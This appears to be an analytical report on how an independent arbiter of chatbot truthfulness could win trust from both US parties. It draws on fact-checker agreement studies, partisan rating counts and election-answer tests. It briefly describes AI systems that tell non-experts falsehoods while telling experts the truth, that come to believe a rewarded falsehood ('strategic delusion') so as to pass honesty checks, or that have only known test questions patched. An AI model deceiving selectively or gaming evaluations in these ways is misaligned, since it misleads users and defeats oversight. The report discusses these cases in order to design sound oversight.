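# What makes a third-party arbiter of AI truthfulness credible across partisan divides

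## What would an arbiter of AI truthfulness do, and what does credible mean?

An arbiter of AI truthfulness is a body outside AI companies and political parties that judges whether AI systems' answers are true and asks other people to accept its verdicts. Research institutes, advocacy groups and start-ups now judge chatbots this way, often in the United States and often around elections. Fact-checking organisations have done similar work on politicians' claims for two decades, and their audience often doubts their fairness. Most research on who trusts such verdicts concerns these organisations and their American readers.

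A dispute over mail ballots in Pennsylvania illustrates the difficulty. In June 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a nonprofit research group, asked six leading chatbots about voting rules in English and Spanish, including whether Pennsylvania notifies voters who make a mistake on a mail ballot. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) report in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* that all six answered, in at least one language, that officials could reject a ballot solely because the date on its outer envelope was missing or wrong. ISD marked those answers as outdated because a federal appeals court had ruled in August 2025 that a faulty date alone cannot disqualify an otherwise valid ballot.

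Supporters of the two parties could easily disagree about that mark. Voters are still supposed to date the envelope under state law, and in February 2026 the Republican National Committee (RNC, 2026) said that counting ballots without a date violates Pennsylvania law. In its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* of December 2026, the Department of Justice told the Supreme Court that the appeals court had decided wrongly and urged the justices to take the case. The Democrats' congressional campaign committee was among the plaintiffs, who alleged that the rule had led officials to discard 10,000 ballots in 2022 and 4,500 in 2024, according to The Daily Signal's *Justices Eye 2 More Election Integrity Cases After Clearing Mail Ballot Counting*.

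An arbiter has to separate several claims here. Pennsylvania's statute does require a date. Whether the judges were right to strike down that requirement is an open legal question. The chatbots claimed that a county may throw out a ballot over the date, which has been false since the appeals court ruling in August 2025 and stays false for as long as the ruling stands. Democracy Docket, a site founded by a Democratic election lawyer, and the conservative Washington Examiner, in *Appeals court rules Pennsylvania date requirement for mail-in ballots is unconstitutional*, describe the ruling's effect similarly. So a verdict confined to what counties may currently do has some chance of being accepted by both sides, and a much better chance than one that seemed to endorse or condemn the requirement itself.

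### Truthfulness, honesty and negligent falsehood

Much of the vocabulary for such verdicts comes from a proposal older than today's tests of chatbots. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) wrote *Truthful AI* when GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, was the leading example of its kind, and they were sketching institutions that did not yet exist. They define three properties of an AI system, each of which can hold to a greater or lesser degree:

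- Truthful: whatever the system states is true. For every statement S, states(S) ⇒ true(S).
- Honest: the system states only what it believes. For every S, states(S) ⇒ believes(S).
- Undeluded: the system believes only what is true. For every S, believes(S) ⇒ true(S).

Honesty and freedom from delusion together imply truthfulness, so an honest system can state a falsehood only where its beliefs are wrong. A chatbot that learned the old Pennsylvania rule and never picked up the new one would be in that position. (A system that never states anything is trivially truthful and honest, which is why developers have to aim for usefulness at the same time.)

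Evans and colleagues want institutions to check truthfulness, with honesty as supporting evidence at most. It is unclear what many AI systems believe, if they believe anything, and a developer could evade an honesty rule by building a system too opaque to examine. If training rewards some falsehood and penalises dishonesty, a system can also satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood, which Evans and colleagues call strategic delusion. Checking statements against the world closes that loophole. It also lets an arbiter with a divided audience find an answer false without accusing anyone of lying.

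AI systems cannot be perfectly truthful, and arbiters do not know every truth. Evans and colleagues therefore propose that AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that a contemporary AI system should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. An evaluator first decides whether the statement was too likely to be false, given its context and how confidently the system made it. Questions that evaluators cannot settle fall under a separate rule. The evaluator then decides whether a contemporary system could have recognised the problem using the information available. The evaluator disregards the abilities of the particular system, because otherwise a company could escape blame by releasing a weak system or one that only appears weak.

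One way to establish that a system could have known better is to compare its answer with what other systems state in the same situation. As Evans and colleagues foresaw, and the Pennsylvania answers show, this comparison gives no ground for faulting any system when they all make the same mistake. Under their alternative, the evaluators and a set of benchmark AI systems each score the statement's accuracy between 0 and 1, and a statement is negligent if both scores fall below a threshold. ISD did not apply either method, but its results suggest negligence. The chatbots had web search switched on and the ruling was ten months old. At least three of the twelve answers to that question were marked neither "outdated" nor "inaccurate", so at least one system could evidently avoid the error in at least one language.

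### Certifying, adjudicating and testing

An arbiter might do more than judge individual answers. The institutions *Truthful AI* describes are mainly certifiers and adjudicators, with public testing as a possible complement or substitute.

A certifier examines a whole system before release. It needs comprehensive access, a sound way to measure truthfulness across many situations, and a market or law that treats certified systems differently from uncertified ones. It also has to guarantee that the public gets the same system it examined. This is difficult because users have no general way to verify what software runs on a company's servers, so Evans and colleagues fall back on occasional audits with severe penalties for cheating. If a system states a negligent falsehood once in a thousand answers, the certifier also needs at least thousands of test questions that resemble what real users ask.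 Whoever captures a certifier gains influence over which systems reach the public, and could withhold certificates from any system not "brainwashed" into the approved opinions.

Adjudication comes after release and works more like a court. Someone reports a statement and the adjudicator rules on it, which requires a record of the conversation, people or software that can handle many cases, and the power to punish violations. It also requires local evidence. A ruling on the Pennsylvania answer, for example, depends on knowing what county election offices do with undated envelopes. The main advantage is that adjudicators see what systems told actual users. The danger is that rulings on individual claims could add up to censorship. Evans and colleagues describe how this might happen. A political faction appoints sympathetic judges, and their early rulings become precedent. AI systems that passed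 under those rulings then help make later ones, so the original bias outlasts the people who introduced it. Evans and colleagues suggest giving evidence more weight than precedent, and perhaps having several bodies, though they concede that more bodies would create more chances for someone to capture one.

Public testers try to get deployed systems to state falsehoods and then publish what they find, much as consumer groups test products. ISD's study is an example. A tester needs far less than a certifier or an adjudicator. It can work with ordinary customer access, a list of questions, a defensible answer key and an audience, but it cannot compel anyone to act. The list of questions is its weak point, because a funder with influence over it could make a favoured chatbot look good, or a rival's look partisan, even if every verdict were correct. Outsiders would not detect this by checking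 individual verdicts. A developer who learned the questions in advance could also fix only those answers.

### Deserving trust and having it

"Credible" can mean that an arbiter deserves trust because its verdicts are accurate, it treats similar cases alike and it corrects its mistakes. It can also mean that both Republicans and Democrats trust it. Surveys measure only how much people trust an arbiter, but readers can easily mistake the results for evidence of whether it deserves that trust.

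Accuracy and trust don't always go together. Fox News was correct when it called the 2020 election for Biden, but Evans and colleagues cite the call as a case in which a source lost the trust of Trump supporters by stating something they believed was false. Chatbots can have the opposite problem. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, which presents a commercial test of how AI systems handle the news, includes a pair of prompts on voter ID laws, one asserting that they protect democracy and the other that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with whichever assertion it was given. Two voters from opposite parties, each asking once, could both be satisfied without learning anything. An arbiter could likewise satisfy both sides without informing them by issuing the same number of False verdicts against each party every month, regardless of what the parties had claimed.

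In this report, an arbiter is credible if people on both sides accept its verdicts for reasons that track accuracy. Readers can seldom redo the research behind a verdict, so they mostly rely on signs, such as whether the arbiter shows its evidence, has ruled against both sides, and admits its errors. A sign tracks accuracy to the extent that a careless or biased arbiter would struggle to produce it. An answer key that anyone can inspect is a fairly good sign by that measure, while a reassuring name is a poor one. Researchers could test for this kind of credibility by checking whether readers still accept the arbiter's verdicts after one hurts their own party, and whether acceptance drops if its error rate climbs.

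### Checking a politician and checking a chatbot

Fact-checkers have been judging the truth of claims the longest. Snopes began in 1994 as a website about urban legends and later moved on to political rumours. The Annenberg Public Policy Center of the University of Pennsylvania launched FactCheck.org in 2003 to monitor the claims of American politicians. A Florida newspaper started PolitiFact in 2007, with ratings that run from True down to "Pants on Fire". The Washington Post's Fact Checker started the same year and became known for awarding up to four Pinocchios. In 2015 the Poynter Institute, a journalism school in Florida, set up the International Fact-Checking Network, which connects such organisations across countries and later gave them a shared code of principles.

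These organisations check claims in much the same way that an AI evaluator checks answers. Both compare a statement with the best available evidence and publish a verdict that readers may not want to hear, and neither has time to check most statements. Findings about the organisations' consistency, their selection of claims and partisan trust in them should therefore apply to AI evaluators to a fair degree.

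The comparison with political fact-checking is weakest on where the statements come from. A fact-checker picks from what politicians have already said, while an evaluator writes the questions that a chatbot answers. ISD chose its ten states partly because their election rules had recently changed or were in dispute, and it warns against reading its figures as a national average. Different questions can produce very different results. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), from a US group concerned with how elections are run, found no factual errors in answers that ChatGPT and Google's AI gave early in the year. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of answers about elections in Forum AI's test contained at least one error. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the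 Midterms Hit*, describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides with error rates as high as 48%. The testers also used different chatbots and different definitions of an error, so the gap between their results doesn't mean that anyone miscounted.

Unlike a politician's stump speech, a chatbot's answers also change with the wording of the question. Utah asks mail voters for a four-digit identification number, but officials can use the signature instead if the number is missing. When ISD asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature fallback. When ISD asked broader questions about voting by mail to which the number was relevant, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the number, and just 4 of those explained the fallback. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* similarly found that many of the six chatbots it covered scored above 90% on multiple-choice news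 questions but did much worse when a question's premise was slightly wrong. The same prompt can also produce different answers on different runs, and ISD ran each prompt only once.

Results also depend on when the answers are collected. In States United's first round, in autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained an error. A few months later none did, but fewer states were covered, so the improvement may be partly an artefact. Google also changed its product in the middle of the second round, replacing written summaries with lists of links for many election questions. The law changes too. About two weeks after ISD collected its answers, the Supreme Court ruled that states may count mail ballots that arrive after Election Day, as Sherman reported in *Supreme Court rules states can count late-arriving mailed ballots, rejecting Trump-led challenge*. An answer that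 correctly called the matter unsettled in mid-June was out of date by the end of the month.

A senator's ratings from 2010 to 2026 form a record of sorts because they all describe the same person, but a chatbot's ratings may describe a model that its developer has since withdrawn. They may not even describe the product the public was using at the time. ISD, for example, reached five of its six models through developer interfaces, which can lack the safeguards built into the consumer apps. For its verdicts to be meaningful, an AI evaluator has to attach a version and a date to each one and keep repeating the test.

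Finally, scale matters because about half of American adults now use chatbots, and roughly a quarter do so daily, according to Pew Research Center figures that States United cites. A televised falsehood reaches everyone in the same words, and some viewers will know better and object, but chatbot conversations are private and vary from user to user. Evans and colleagues point out that a system could mislead the people who know least about a subject while telling experts the truth, so the people able to expose the falsehood would never see it. Scale also helps, since one repair to a model can correct the answer for everyone who asks afterwards. But developers may also train their systems on an arbiter's verdicts, a use that Evans and colleagues expect and encourage, and a mistaken verdict would then reach the same millions of people.

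## Do fact-checkers reach the same verdicts?

A verdict is easier to trust if a second competent checker would have reached the same one. Researchers have compared professional fact-checkers for over a decade and have reported agreement rates from below half to 100%. Much of that range comes from differences in how they measured agreement. Fact-checkers rarely rate a claim true when another rates it false, but they often disagree about how false a claim is, and probably disagree more when each works alone on a new claim.

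### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same verdict. It flatters raters who nearly always give the same answer, because they would often coincide even if neither had looked at the evidence. Chance-corrected measures allow for this. The best known, for two raters, is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

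Chance agreement depends on how often each checker uses each verdict. Suppose two checkers each rate 90% of claims false and the rest true, and agree on 85% of them. If they had assigned verdicts at random in those proportions, both would have chosen false for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of claims and true for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. If each checker had instead split the verdicts evenly, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

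The low figure reflects a real weakness, because the lopsided pair rarely agree on which claims are true. Out of 1,000 claims, they agree that 825 are false and 25 are true. Each rates 100 claims true in total, so when one rates a claim true, the other agrees only 25% of the time. In the evenly split pair, the other agrees 85% of the time.

Fleiss' kappa measures the same thing for three or more raters. It averages agreement over every pair of raters and estimates chance agreement from the overall share of each verdict. By convention, researchers call values from 0.21 to 0.40 fair and from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, though these cut-offs have no theoretical basis. Ordinary kappa treats all mismatches equally, so Half True against Mostly True counts as much as True against False. A weighted kappa gives partial credit when verdicts are close.

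### Published verdicts on the same claim

The highest agreement rates come from campaign advertising. Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler had argued that fact-checkers' methods were too unscientific to be worth keeping. Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, answered them with a study of television ads from the 2008 and 2012 presidential campaigns that found high consistency. For the same campaigns, the American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* reports 95% to 100% agreement among FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker, over 53 claims in 2008 and 97 in 2012. The 95% figure reflects one disagreement in 19 claims.

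Chance cannot explain figures this high. Even if nine in ten of the claims were inaccurate, 98% agreement would give a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of about 0.89. But Amazeen's scoring did raise agreement by counting every grade of inaccuracy as the same. She did this because one Pinocchio did not consistently correspond to Mostly True, as she told Poynter (2017). The fact-checkers therefore agreed on whether an ad was inaccurate, but her method could not measure how much they differed on the degree of inaccuracy.

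Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, kept the outlets' graded ratings and found less agreement. She collected 1,178 PolitiFact articles and 325 from the Fact Checker about statements by the 2016 presidential candidates. Two raters, working from the headlines, identified 77 statements that both outlets had covered. The outlets gave identical ratings to 49 of these (64%) and close ratings to another 22, and Cohen's kappa was 0.47. They agreed fairly often on obvious truths and outright falsehoods but much less often around Half True and Mostly False. Lim connects this disagreement with politicians' habit of wording claims ambiguously.

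Two articles have since used those 77 statements to support opposite arguments, each citing a correct figure. *Fact checking*, an archived web article, adds the identical and close ratings together and reports about 92% agreement. The Washington Stand's *Studies Show Professional Fact-Checking Is Subjective* (2024) instead cites the kappa of 0.47. The Washington Stand's publisher is the Family Research Council, a conservative advocacy group that had disputed a fact-checker's label on one of its own posts.

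The abstract of an earlier draft of Lim's paper, which appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gave a kappa of 0.52 and called this far below what social scientists accept. The draft also reported that 14 of 70 statements had received "completely opposite ratings", and news sites repeated this claim in headlines. Poynter, which owned the newspaper behind PolitiFact, checked the draft's tables and found no statement that one outlet had rated wholly true and the other wholly false.

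Lim classed these verdicts as opposites by dividing each scale in two. PolitiFact's Half True and the Post's Two Pinocchios went into the upper half, and Mostly False and Three Pinocchios into the lower. A statement that PolitiFact rated Mostly False and the Post gave Two Pinocchios therefore counted as a contradiction, even though PolitiFact's editor, Angie Holan, thought those two ratings could mean the same thing. Four of the supposed opposites were of this kind, and three more paired Half True with Three Pinocchios. Amazeen's division, which put all ratings that found any inaccuracy on one side, would have counted the first four as agreement.

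Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, compared far more verdicts by having software match the claims. They gathered 11,639 articles from Snopes and 10,710 from PolitiFact, published between January 2016 and August 2022, and paired claims whose wording was similar enough. Of the 749 pairs, 521 (69.6%) had identical ratings. The researchers then read the other 228 to find out why the ratings differed:

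- In 98 pairs, Snopes used a finer set of ratings, with labels such as Miscaptioned or Satire that PolitiFact lacks.
- In 59, the two had focused on different aspects. Both found that members of Congress had not voted themselves a 21% pay rise, but PolitiFact softened its verdict to Mostly False because their office budgets had grown.
- In 57, the claims were not really the same. One concerned whether five people died during the Capitol riot, and its supposed match concerned whether only one did.
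- In 13, Snopes had found a claim unproven and PolitiFact had found it false.
- The last was a true conflict. Ben Carson had written in 2014 that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose his citizenship and face deportation. Snopes took him to mean immigrants and rated a claim to that effect Mostly True. PolitiFact thought he could have meant any American, and rated it Mostly False.

The figure of one conflict in 749 pairs probably overstates agreement among fact-checkers. Lee and colleagues tuned their matching software on Lim's 77 statements, and even there, according to their *Matching claims appendix*, a quarter of the pairs it proposed were wrong. At that rate, about 187 of the 749 pairs would be mismatches. The researchers read only the pairs with different ratings, where they found 57 mismatches, so perhaps 130 more remain among the 521 pairs with identical ratings. Two unrelated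 claims that were both rated false would count as agreement.

Lee and colleagues don't report a kappa either, even though only 10.95% of PolitiFact's articles and 28.65% of Snopes's ended in True or Mostly True. They chose these fact-checkers partly because their rating systems were comparable (appendix, *The four fact checkers*), so organisations with less similar scales might agree less often. Their reading of the 228 pairs is still valuable because it found little dispute about the underlying facts.

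Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, reached a similar conclusion about Donald Trump's first term. Of 513 Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse, they found 77.4% in the Post's database of 30,573 false or misleading claims. The two outlets' grades for the 109 statements they had both rated had a correlation of 0.45, where 1 would mean that the grades rose and fell together perfectly. The outlets nearly always agreed about statements that PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire, while Half True statements received almost any number of Pinocchios. For instance, the Post gave four Pinocchios to Trump's claim that he had won awards for environmental protection, but PolitiFact called it Half True because he had once received an award for donating land.

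Markowitz and colleagues conclude that PolitiFact and the Washington Post almost always agree on whether a statement is true or false. Their main comparison could hardly have shown disagreement, because the Post's database contains only statements that its staff considered false or misleading, and every statement found there counted as agreement. Statements the Post considered true would have been missing, as would those it never checked. The more informative test used 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True, one of which appeared in the Post's database. The researchers also sampled 100 of PolitiFact's checks. Snopes had covered eight of those statements and FactCheck.org 21, and neither disagreed with PolitiFact on any of them.

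In *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics*, Marietta, Barker and Bowser (2015) compared how PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and the Fact Checker covered whole issues, to see whether a citizen would get the same picture of climate change, racism or the national debt from each. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, all three sites agreed that climate change exists, but they disagreed about the consequences of the debt, and only PolitiFact had assessed the influence of racism. Some of these differences arose because the sites checked different statements. The results also suggest that fact-checkers can agree on individual claims and still give rather different guidance on a subject, especially one like the debt, where much depends on forecasts.

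Evidence from outside the United States is thin. Lelo studied five Brazilian organisations during the 2022 presidential election. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) reports that 142 of the 600 fact-checks he examined overlapped, and that 97 of those (68%) agreed on the verdict. The FACTors dataset could support a much broader comparison. It contains 118,112 claims that 39 organisations checked in English between 1995 and 2025, and 7,327 of its fact-checks cover 2,977 claims that more than one organisation examined.

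Altuncu and colleagues do not calculate an agreement rate, and anyone who does will have to separate disagreements between fact-checkers from software errors. A program matched the claims, using a threshold at which 95% of matches in a sample were correct, and nobody reviewed the final matches by hand. Because the organisations word their verdicts differently, a language model also sorted about 45,800 of them into six standard categories. It was right 85% of the time in testing, so two identical verdicts could easily land in different categories.

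### Professionals working separately

All these comparisons depend on claims that two organisations both chose to check. Researchers have also given several professionals the same material and asked each for a verdict on every item.

For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) hired three experienced freelance fact-checkers to rate 207 news articles. Facebook supplied the articles, using algorithms that favoured pieces that were widely shared, dealt with civic or health topics, or seemed likely to mislead. The fact-checkers practised on 20 articles, with feedback and discussion, and then researched the rest without consulting one another. They could label each article true, misleading or false, or say that they couldn't tell. All three gave the same answer for 49.3% of the articles, two of the three agreed on another 42.0%, and all three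 differed on the remaining 8.7%. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.38.

The fact-checkers also scored each article's accuracy on finer scales. The average correlation between two fact-checkers' scores was 0.62. It was lower for political articles (0.56) than for other articles (0.69).

Carelessness does not seem to explain the disagreements, since Allen and colleagues saw "real, reasoned disagreements" in the practice round rather than misunderstandings or sloppy work. Four journalists with experience of American politics later rated the same articles, and their scores correlated with one another at 0.67 on average. Their average score correlated at 0.81 with the average of the original three. Averaging evidently cancels out some of the raters' individual quirks, which is a good reason for an arbiter to use a panel.

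*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) found that people who searched online about a false story became more likely to believe it. The study used newly published articles, which the researchers selected each day from the most popular in a range of liberal and conservative outlets, both mainstream and low-quality. A panel of six professionals from national news organisations, usually with five taking part, rated each article's central claim as "true", "false or misleading" or "could not determine". Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

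The panel in this study was unanimous on only 44.62% of the articles, a figure The Washington Stand emphasizes. Unanimity among five people is a strict standard, though. If each panelist independently had an 85% chance of giving the consensus answer, all five would give it for only about 44% of articles.

Disagreements among the fact-checkers affected what Aslett and colleagues could conclude. They repeated their analysis using only the false articles whose verdict would have stayed the same if one panel member had changed their mind. Searching online still appeared to increase belief in these articles, but in two of the four studies the effect was no longer statistically significant when readers simply classed articles as true or not.

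### Why the figures differ

The studies' raw agreement rates are closer than their reputations suggest. On average, two of Allen and colleagues' fact-checkers gave the same label to about 63% of the articles (the 49.3% on which all three agreed, plus a third of the 42.0% on which only two did). Lim's two outlets gave the same rating to 64% of their shared statements, the Brazilian organisations agreed on 68%, and Snopes and PolitiFact on 70%. The studies differ most in their treatment of the remaining third. Lee and colleagues looked for a reason behind every mismatch and usually found one, whereas Allen and colleagues left the mismatches as they were.

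The choice of items probably explains some of the remaining difference. A fact-checking organisation can avoid claims it is unlikely to settle. PolitiFact requires a verifiable fact before it starts, and FactCheck.org usually stops work once a claim appears to be true, according to Markowitz and colleagues. Two organisations overlap only on claims that both thought worth checking and managed to finish checking, which favours popular falsehoods with plenty of evidence against them. The hired professionals had to judge whatever items an algorithm or a popularity ranking produced. An AI evaluator's raters similarly have to mark every answer a chatbot gives.

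Finer rating scales give fact-checkers more chances to differ by a single grade. Merging grades raises raw agreement, but it also raises the agreement expected by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance, may not improve. The category "misleading" is particularly hard to apply consistently because two people can accept the same facts and still disagree about whether an omission matters. ISD's labels for chatbots' answers leave similar room for doubt, since an answer that gives last year's ballot rule fits both "outdated" and "inaccurate".

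Fact-checkers can also read one another's published work, and they often link to it, as the American Press Institute observes. On 9 April 2021 Snopes rated as unproven a claim that the rapper DMX had received a Covid vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later PolitiFact cited the Snopes article but rated the claim false, perhaps because more evidence had come in. When a second organisation repeats the first one's verdict after reading it, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Allen and colleagues' raters worked without conferring, and Aslett and colleagues' panel judged articles so new that there was seldom an earlier verdict to find.

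These conditions changed together across studies, so nobody can say how much each contributes. A researcher could find out by having the same professionals rate the same claims with and without access to earlier fact-checks, and on coarse and fine scales.

### Agreement and accuracy

Fact-checkers who agree may still be wrong. Suppose two checkers each get 10% of their true-or-false verdicts wrong. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of claims, and the verdicts they agree on are wrong about 1% of the time. If they use the same sources and make the same errors, they agree on every claim and are wrong on 10% of them. An outsider who saw only the agreement rates would trust the second pair more, even though the verdicts it agrees on are less reliable.

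The chatbots made the same error about Pennsylvania ballots, so a reader who consulted several of them to be safe could easily have become more confident in the outdated rule.

The Washington Stand makes a similar allegation about fact-checkers' sources. FactCheck.org had rated a Family Research Council interview partly false for claiming that a proposed World Health Organization agreement on pandemics threatened national sovereignty. The Washington Stand objects that FactCheck.org quoted only one expert, a law professor who had helped to draft the agreement. FactCheck.org replied that international obligations would not stop a country from setting policy within its own borders. The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a threat to sovereignty. But if a second organisation had relied on the same professor, its matching verdict would have done little to answer the complaint about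 evidence.

Markowitz and colleagues tried to get around this problem. All four of them checked ten of Trump's statements without consulting any published fact-check. They were unanimous on eight. On the other two, three of them rated the statement false, while one also thought it false but considered the evidence too ambiguous to say so. The results supported the published verdicts, but ten statements is a small sample, and four co-authors may share an outlook as easily as journalists do. A better test would include people with different politics. Somewhat encouragingly, Allen and colleagues found that small, politically balanced groups of lay people matched the professionals' average about as well as the professionals matched one another.

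If an article has one correct label and two fact-checkers choose different ones, at least one of them must be wrong. Their average error rate is therefore at least half the rate at which they disagree. Allen and colleagues' fact-checkers disagreed in about 37% of comparisons, so if every article had one correct label, they mislabelled at least 18% of the articles on average. Otherwise, some articles had no single correct label, and the labels need better definitions.

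### What an AI evaluator should publish

An evaluator should collect its raters' verdicts before they talk to one another. PolitiFact settles a rating by submitting the reporter's recommendation to at least three editors, according to Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact checkers*. Such discussion may well improve a verdict, but readers cannot see from the final rating alone how far apart the editors were at the start. The evaluator can publish both the separate ratings and the final one. It should also disclose how many people rated each answer, whether they knew which company's chatbot had produced it, and whether they could look up existing fact-checks.

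Raw agreement will usually look high, because many tests find errors in only a small share of answers. If two raters each marked 8% of answers as wrong at random, about the error rate that States United first found for ChatGPT, they would agree on 85% of all answers. An evaluator therefore needs to report agreement corrected for chance, name the measure, and show how often each verdict occurred. Where the verdicts form a scale, a weighted kappa and a full table of who gave which rating would let outsiders see whether the disagreements were small or large.

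The evaluator should report how often one rater agreed when the other marked an answer wrong, a simpler number that most readers will find more useful. It should report this separately for political questions, because Allen and colleagues' fact-checkers agreed less about political articles than about others.

Contested answers can also decide which chatbot scores higher. An evaluator can easily adapt Aslett and colleagues' check by recalculating the scores using only answers whose verdict would stay the same if one rater changed their mind. If one chatbot's lead over another disappears, the evaluator should report that the test found no reliable difference between them.

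None of these figures would reveal a mistake that all the raters shared. To find such mistakes, the evaluator could ask people outside the organisation to recheck a random sample of verdicts, including verdicts that an answer was correct, against statutes, court rulings and other original documents. It could publish the error rate they find.

Comparing fact-checking organisations will take some planning. Lim and Markowitz's team could compare PolitiFact with the Washington Post because both had covered the same politicians for years, but such opportunities may become rarer. Ryan (2026), of the Duke Reporters' Lab, counted 437 active fact-checking projects in June 2026. About three times as many projects closed in 2025 as opened, and in July of that year Glenn Kessler, who ran the Post's Fact Checker, took a buyout. AI evaluators overlap even less, since each writes its own questions and tests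 its own selection of chatbots. Two evaluators could create overlap by exchanging a few hundred saved answers, with the original verdicts removed, and rating each other's.

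## Does the choice of claims make fact-checkers look partisan?

A fact-checker can be right about every claim it examines and still mislead readers about who tells the truth. Suppose two senators each make 100 statements, 10 of which are false. If a fact-checker examines the first senator's 10 false statements and 10 of the second's true ones, it will publish 20 correct verdicts, but readers will conclude that the first senator always lies and the second never does. Rechecking the verdicts would not reveal the problem, because it comes from claim selection, the choice of which statements to check.

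The choice of which claims to check can also change what people think of the unchecked ones. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites an experiment in which labels on some false headlines made the unlabelled headlines seem more accurate. A party whose falsehoods go unchecked may therefore gain some credibility as well as escape criticism.

### Verdict counts by party

In the United States, complaints about selection usually start from a count of verdicts. Eric Ostermeier, a political scientist at the University of Minnesota, published one on his site Smart Politics (2011). He went through 511 statements that PolitiFact had rated between January 2010 and January 2011, most of them by current or former officeholders:

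| PolitiFact rating | Republican officeholders | Democratic officeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Pants on Fire | 23 | 4 |
| False | 51 | 18 |
| Barely True | 27 | 22 |
| Half True | 30 | 59 |
| Mostly True | 31 | 48 |
| True | 29 | 28 |
| Total | 191 | 179 |

PolitiFact gave the parties almost equal attention, but it rated 39% of the Republican statements False or Pants on Fire, against 12% of the Democratic ones. Ostermeier assumed for the sake of argument that the ratings were fair, and asked how PolitiFact had chosen the statements, which its site did not explain. He conceded that Republicans might have said more false things, but ended by suggesting that PolitiFact was targeting Republicans.

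The size of the gap depends heavily on which ratings count as false. If Half True is included, the same table gives 69% for Republicans and 58% for Democrats. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois (2025), in *Why Us and not Them?*, also counted Half True as false and found 69% and 56% in PolitiFact's output from 2009 to 2013. PolitiFact had checked Republicans far more often, about 2,200 times against 1,200, though their sample included people who had never held office. Ostermeier found hardly any difference among commentators and advocacy groups. PolitiFact rated 29% of conservatives' statements and 31% of liberals' False or Pants on Fire, but he had only about 80 statements.

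MinnPost's *Politifact responds to U researcher’s anti-GOP bias claim* (2011) includes a response from PolitiFact's founder, Bill Adair, who wrote that PolitiFact used news judgment to choose claims that would make readers wonder whether they were true. He added that liberals had complained of bias that same week over False ratings for President Obama. When another count appeared two years later, he said more bluntly, "We are journalists, not social scientists." PolitiFact had never claimed to draw a random sample.

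But Adair had also invited people to read the ratings as if they were representative. Ostermeier quotes him comparing a politician's combined ratings to the career statistics on the back of a baseball card. A batting average covers every official time at bat, whereas a politician's PolitiFact record covers only the statements that an editor found interesting. Past ratings can also influence which statements are checked later. PolitiFact's editor explained in *PolitiFact is not biased* (Holan, 2018) that it uses no quotas and tends to check more statements from anyone who has made a series of inaccurate ones. This is a sensible way to find falsehoods, but it means that, of two equally careless politicians, the one whose errors PolitiFact noticed first may end up with more False ratings.

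Other counts have found much the same pattern. Lucas Graves, a journalism scholar, listed several of them in Columbia Journalism Review in 2013. The Center for Media and Public Affairs, a research group at George Mason University, found that PolitiFact was three times as likely to give its two worst ratings to Republican statements as to Democratic ones. The Washington Post's Fact Checker gave Republicans four Pinocchios at twice the rate it gave them to Democrats. The pattern is fairly stable, at least for those years, and the argument is about its cause.

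### Why counting cannot settle it

The ratio of False verdicts between two parties can't show whether one party is less truthful or the checker examines more of its false statements. Suppose party A makes 100 false statements and party B makes 200. A checker who examines all of them will publish False verdicts in a ratio of 1 to 2. The ratio is the same if each party makes 150 false statements and the checker examines 50 of A's and 100 of B's.

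The same ambiguity affects percentages. For each party:

odds of a False verdict = odds that a statement is false × (chance of checking a false statement ÷ chance of checking any other statement)

In Ostermeier's table, Republicans have 74 statements in the two worst categories and 117 in the others, so the odds of a Republican statement being in the worst two are 0.63. Democrats have 22 and 157, which gives odds of 0.14, so the Republican odds are about 4.5 times as high. If PolitiFact selected statements from both parties in the same way, the odds that a Republican statement was false really were 4.5 times the Democratic odds. If the parties were equally truthful, PolitiFact's preference for false statements must have been 4.5 times as strong when it looked at Republicans. Truthfulness and selection could also each have contributed a factor of a little over 2, since the verdicts alone are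 consistent with any two factors that multiply to 4.5.

To learn more from the counts, Andreottola and Louis-Sidois modelled how politicians respond to being checked. In their model, two rival politicians each present a fact to voters, and one who has no true fact can either admit it or make one up. The fact-checker can examine only one of them, and a politician caught fabricating loses the election and suffers some shame. A neutral checker, who wants only to catch falsehoods, will examine whichever politician is more likely to be lying. That scrutiny makes the politician more careful, until both are equally likely to lie. A neutral checker should therefore find the same share of each side's checked claims to be false, even if one party lacks true facts more often.

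PolitiFact found unequal shares, so Andreottola and Louis-Sidois conclude that it was not neutral. They cannot tell which party it favoured, however. PolitiFact may have wanted to expose Republicans and vindicate Democrats. It may instead have had a mild preference for catching Democrats, who responded by lying less. (This second explanation also requires that Republicans lack true facts more often and that the shame of exposure is small.)

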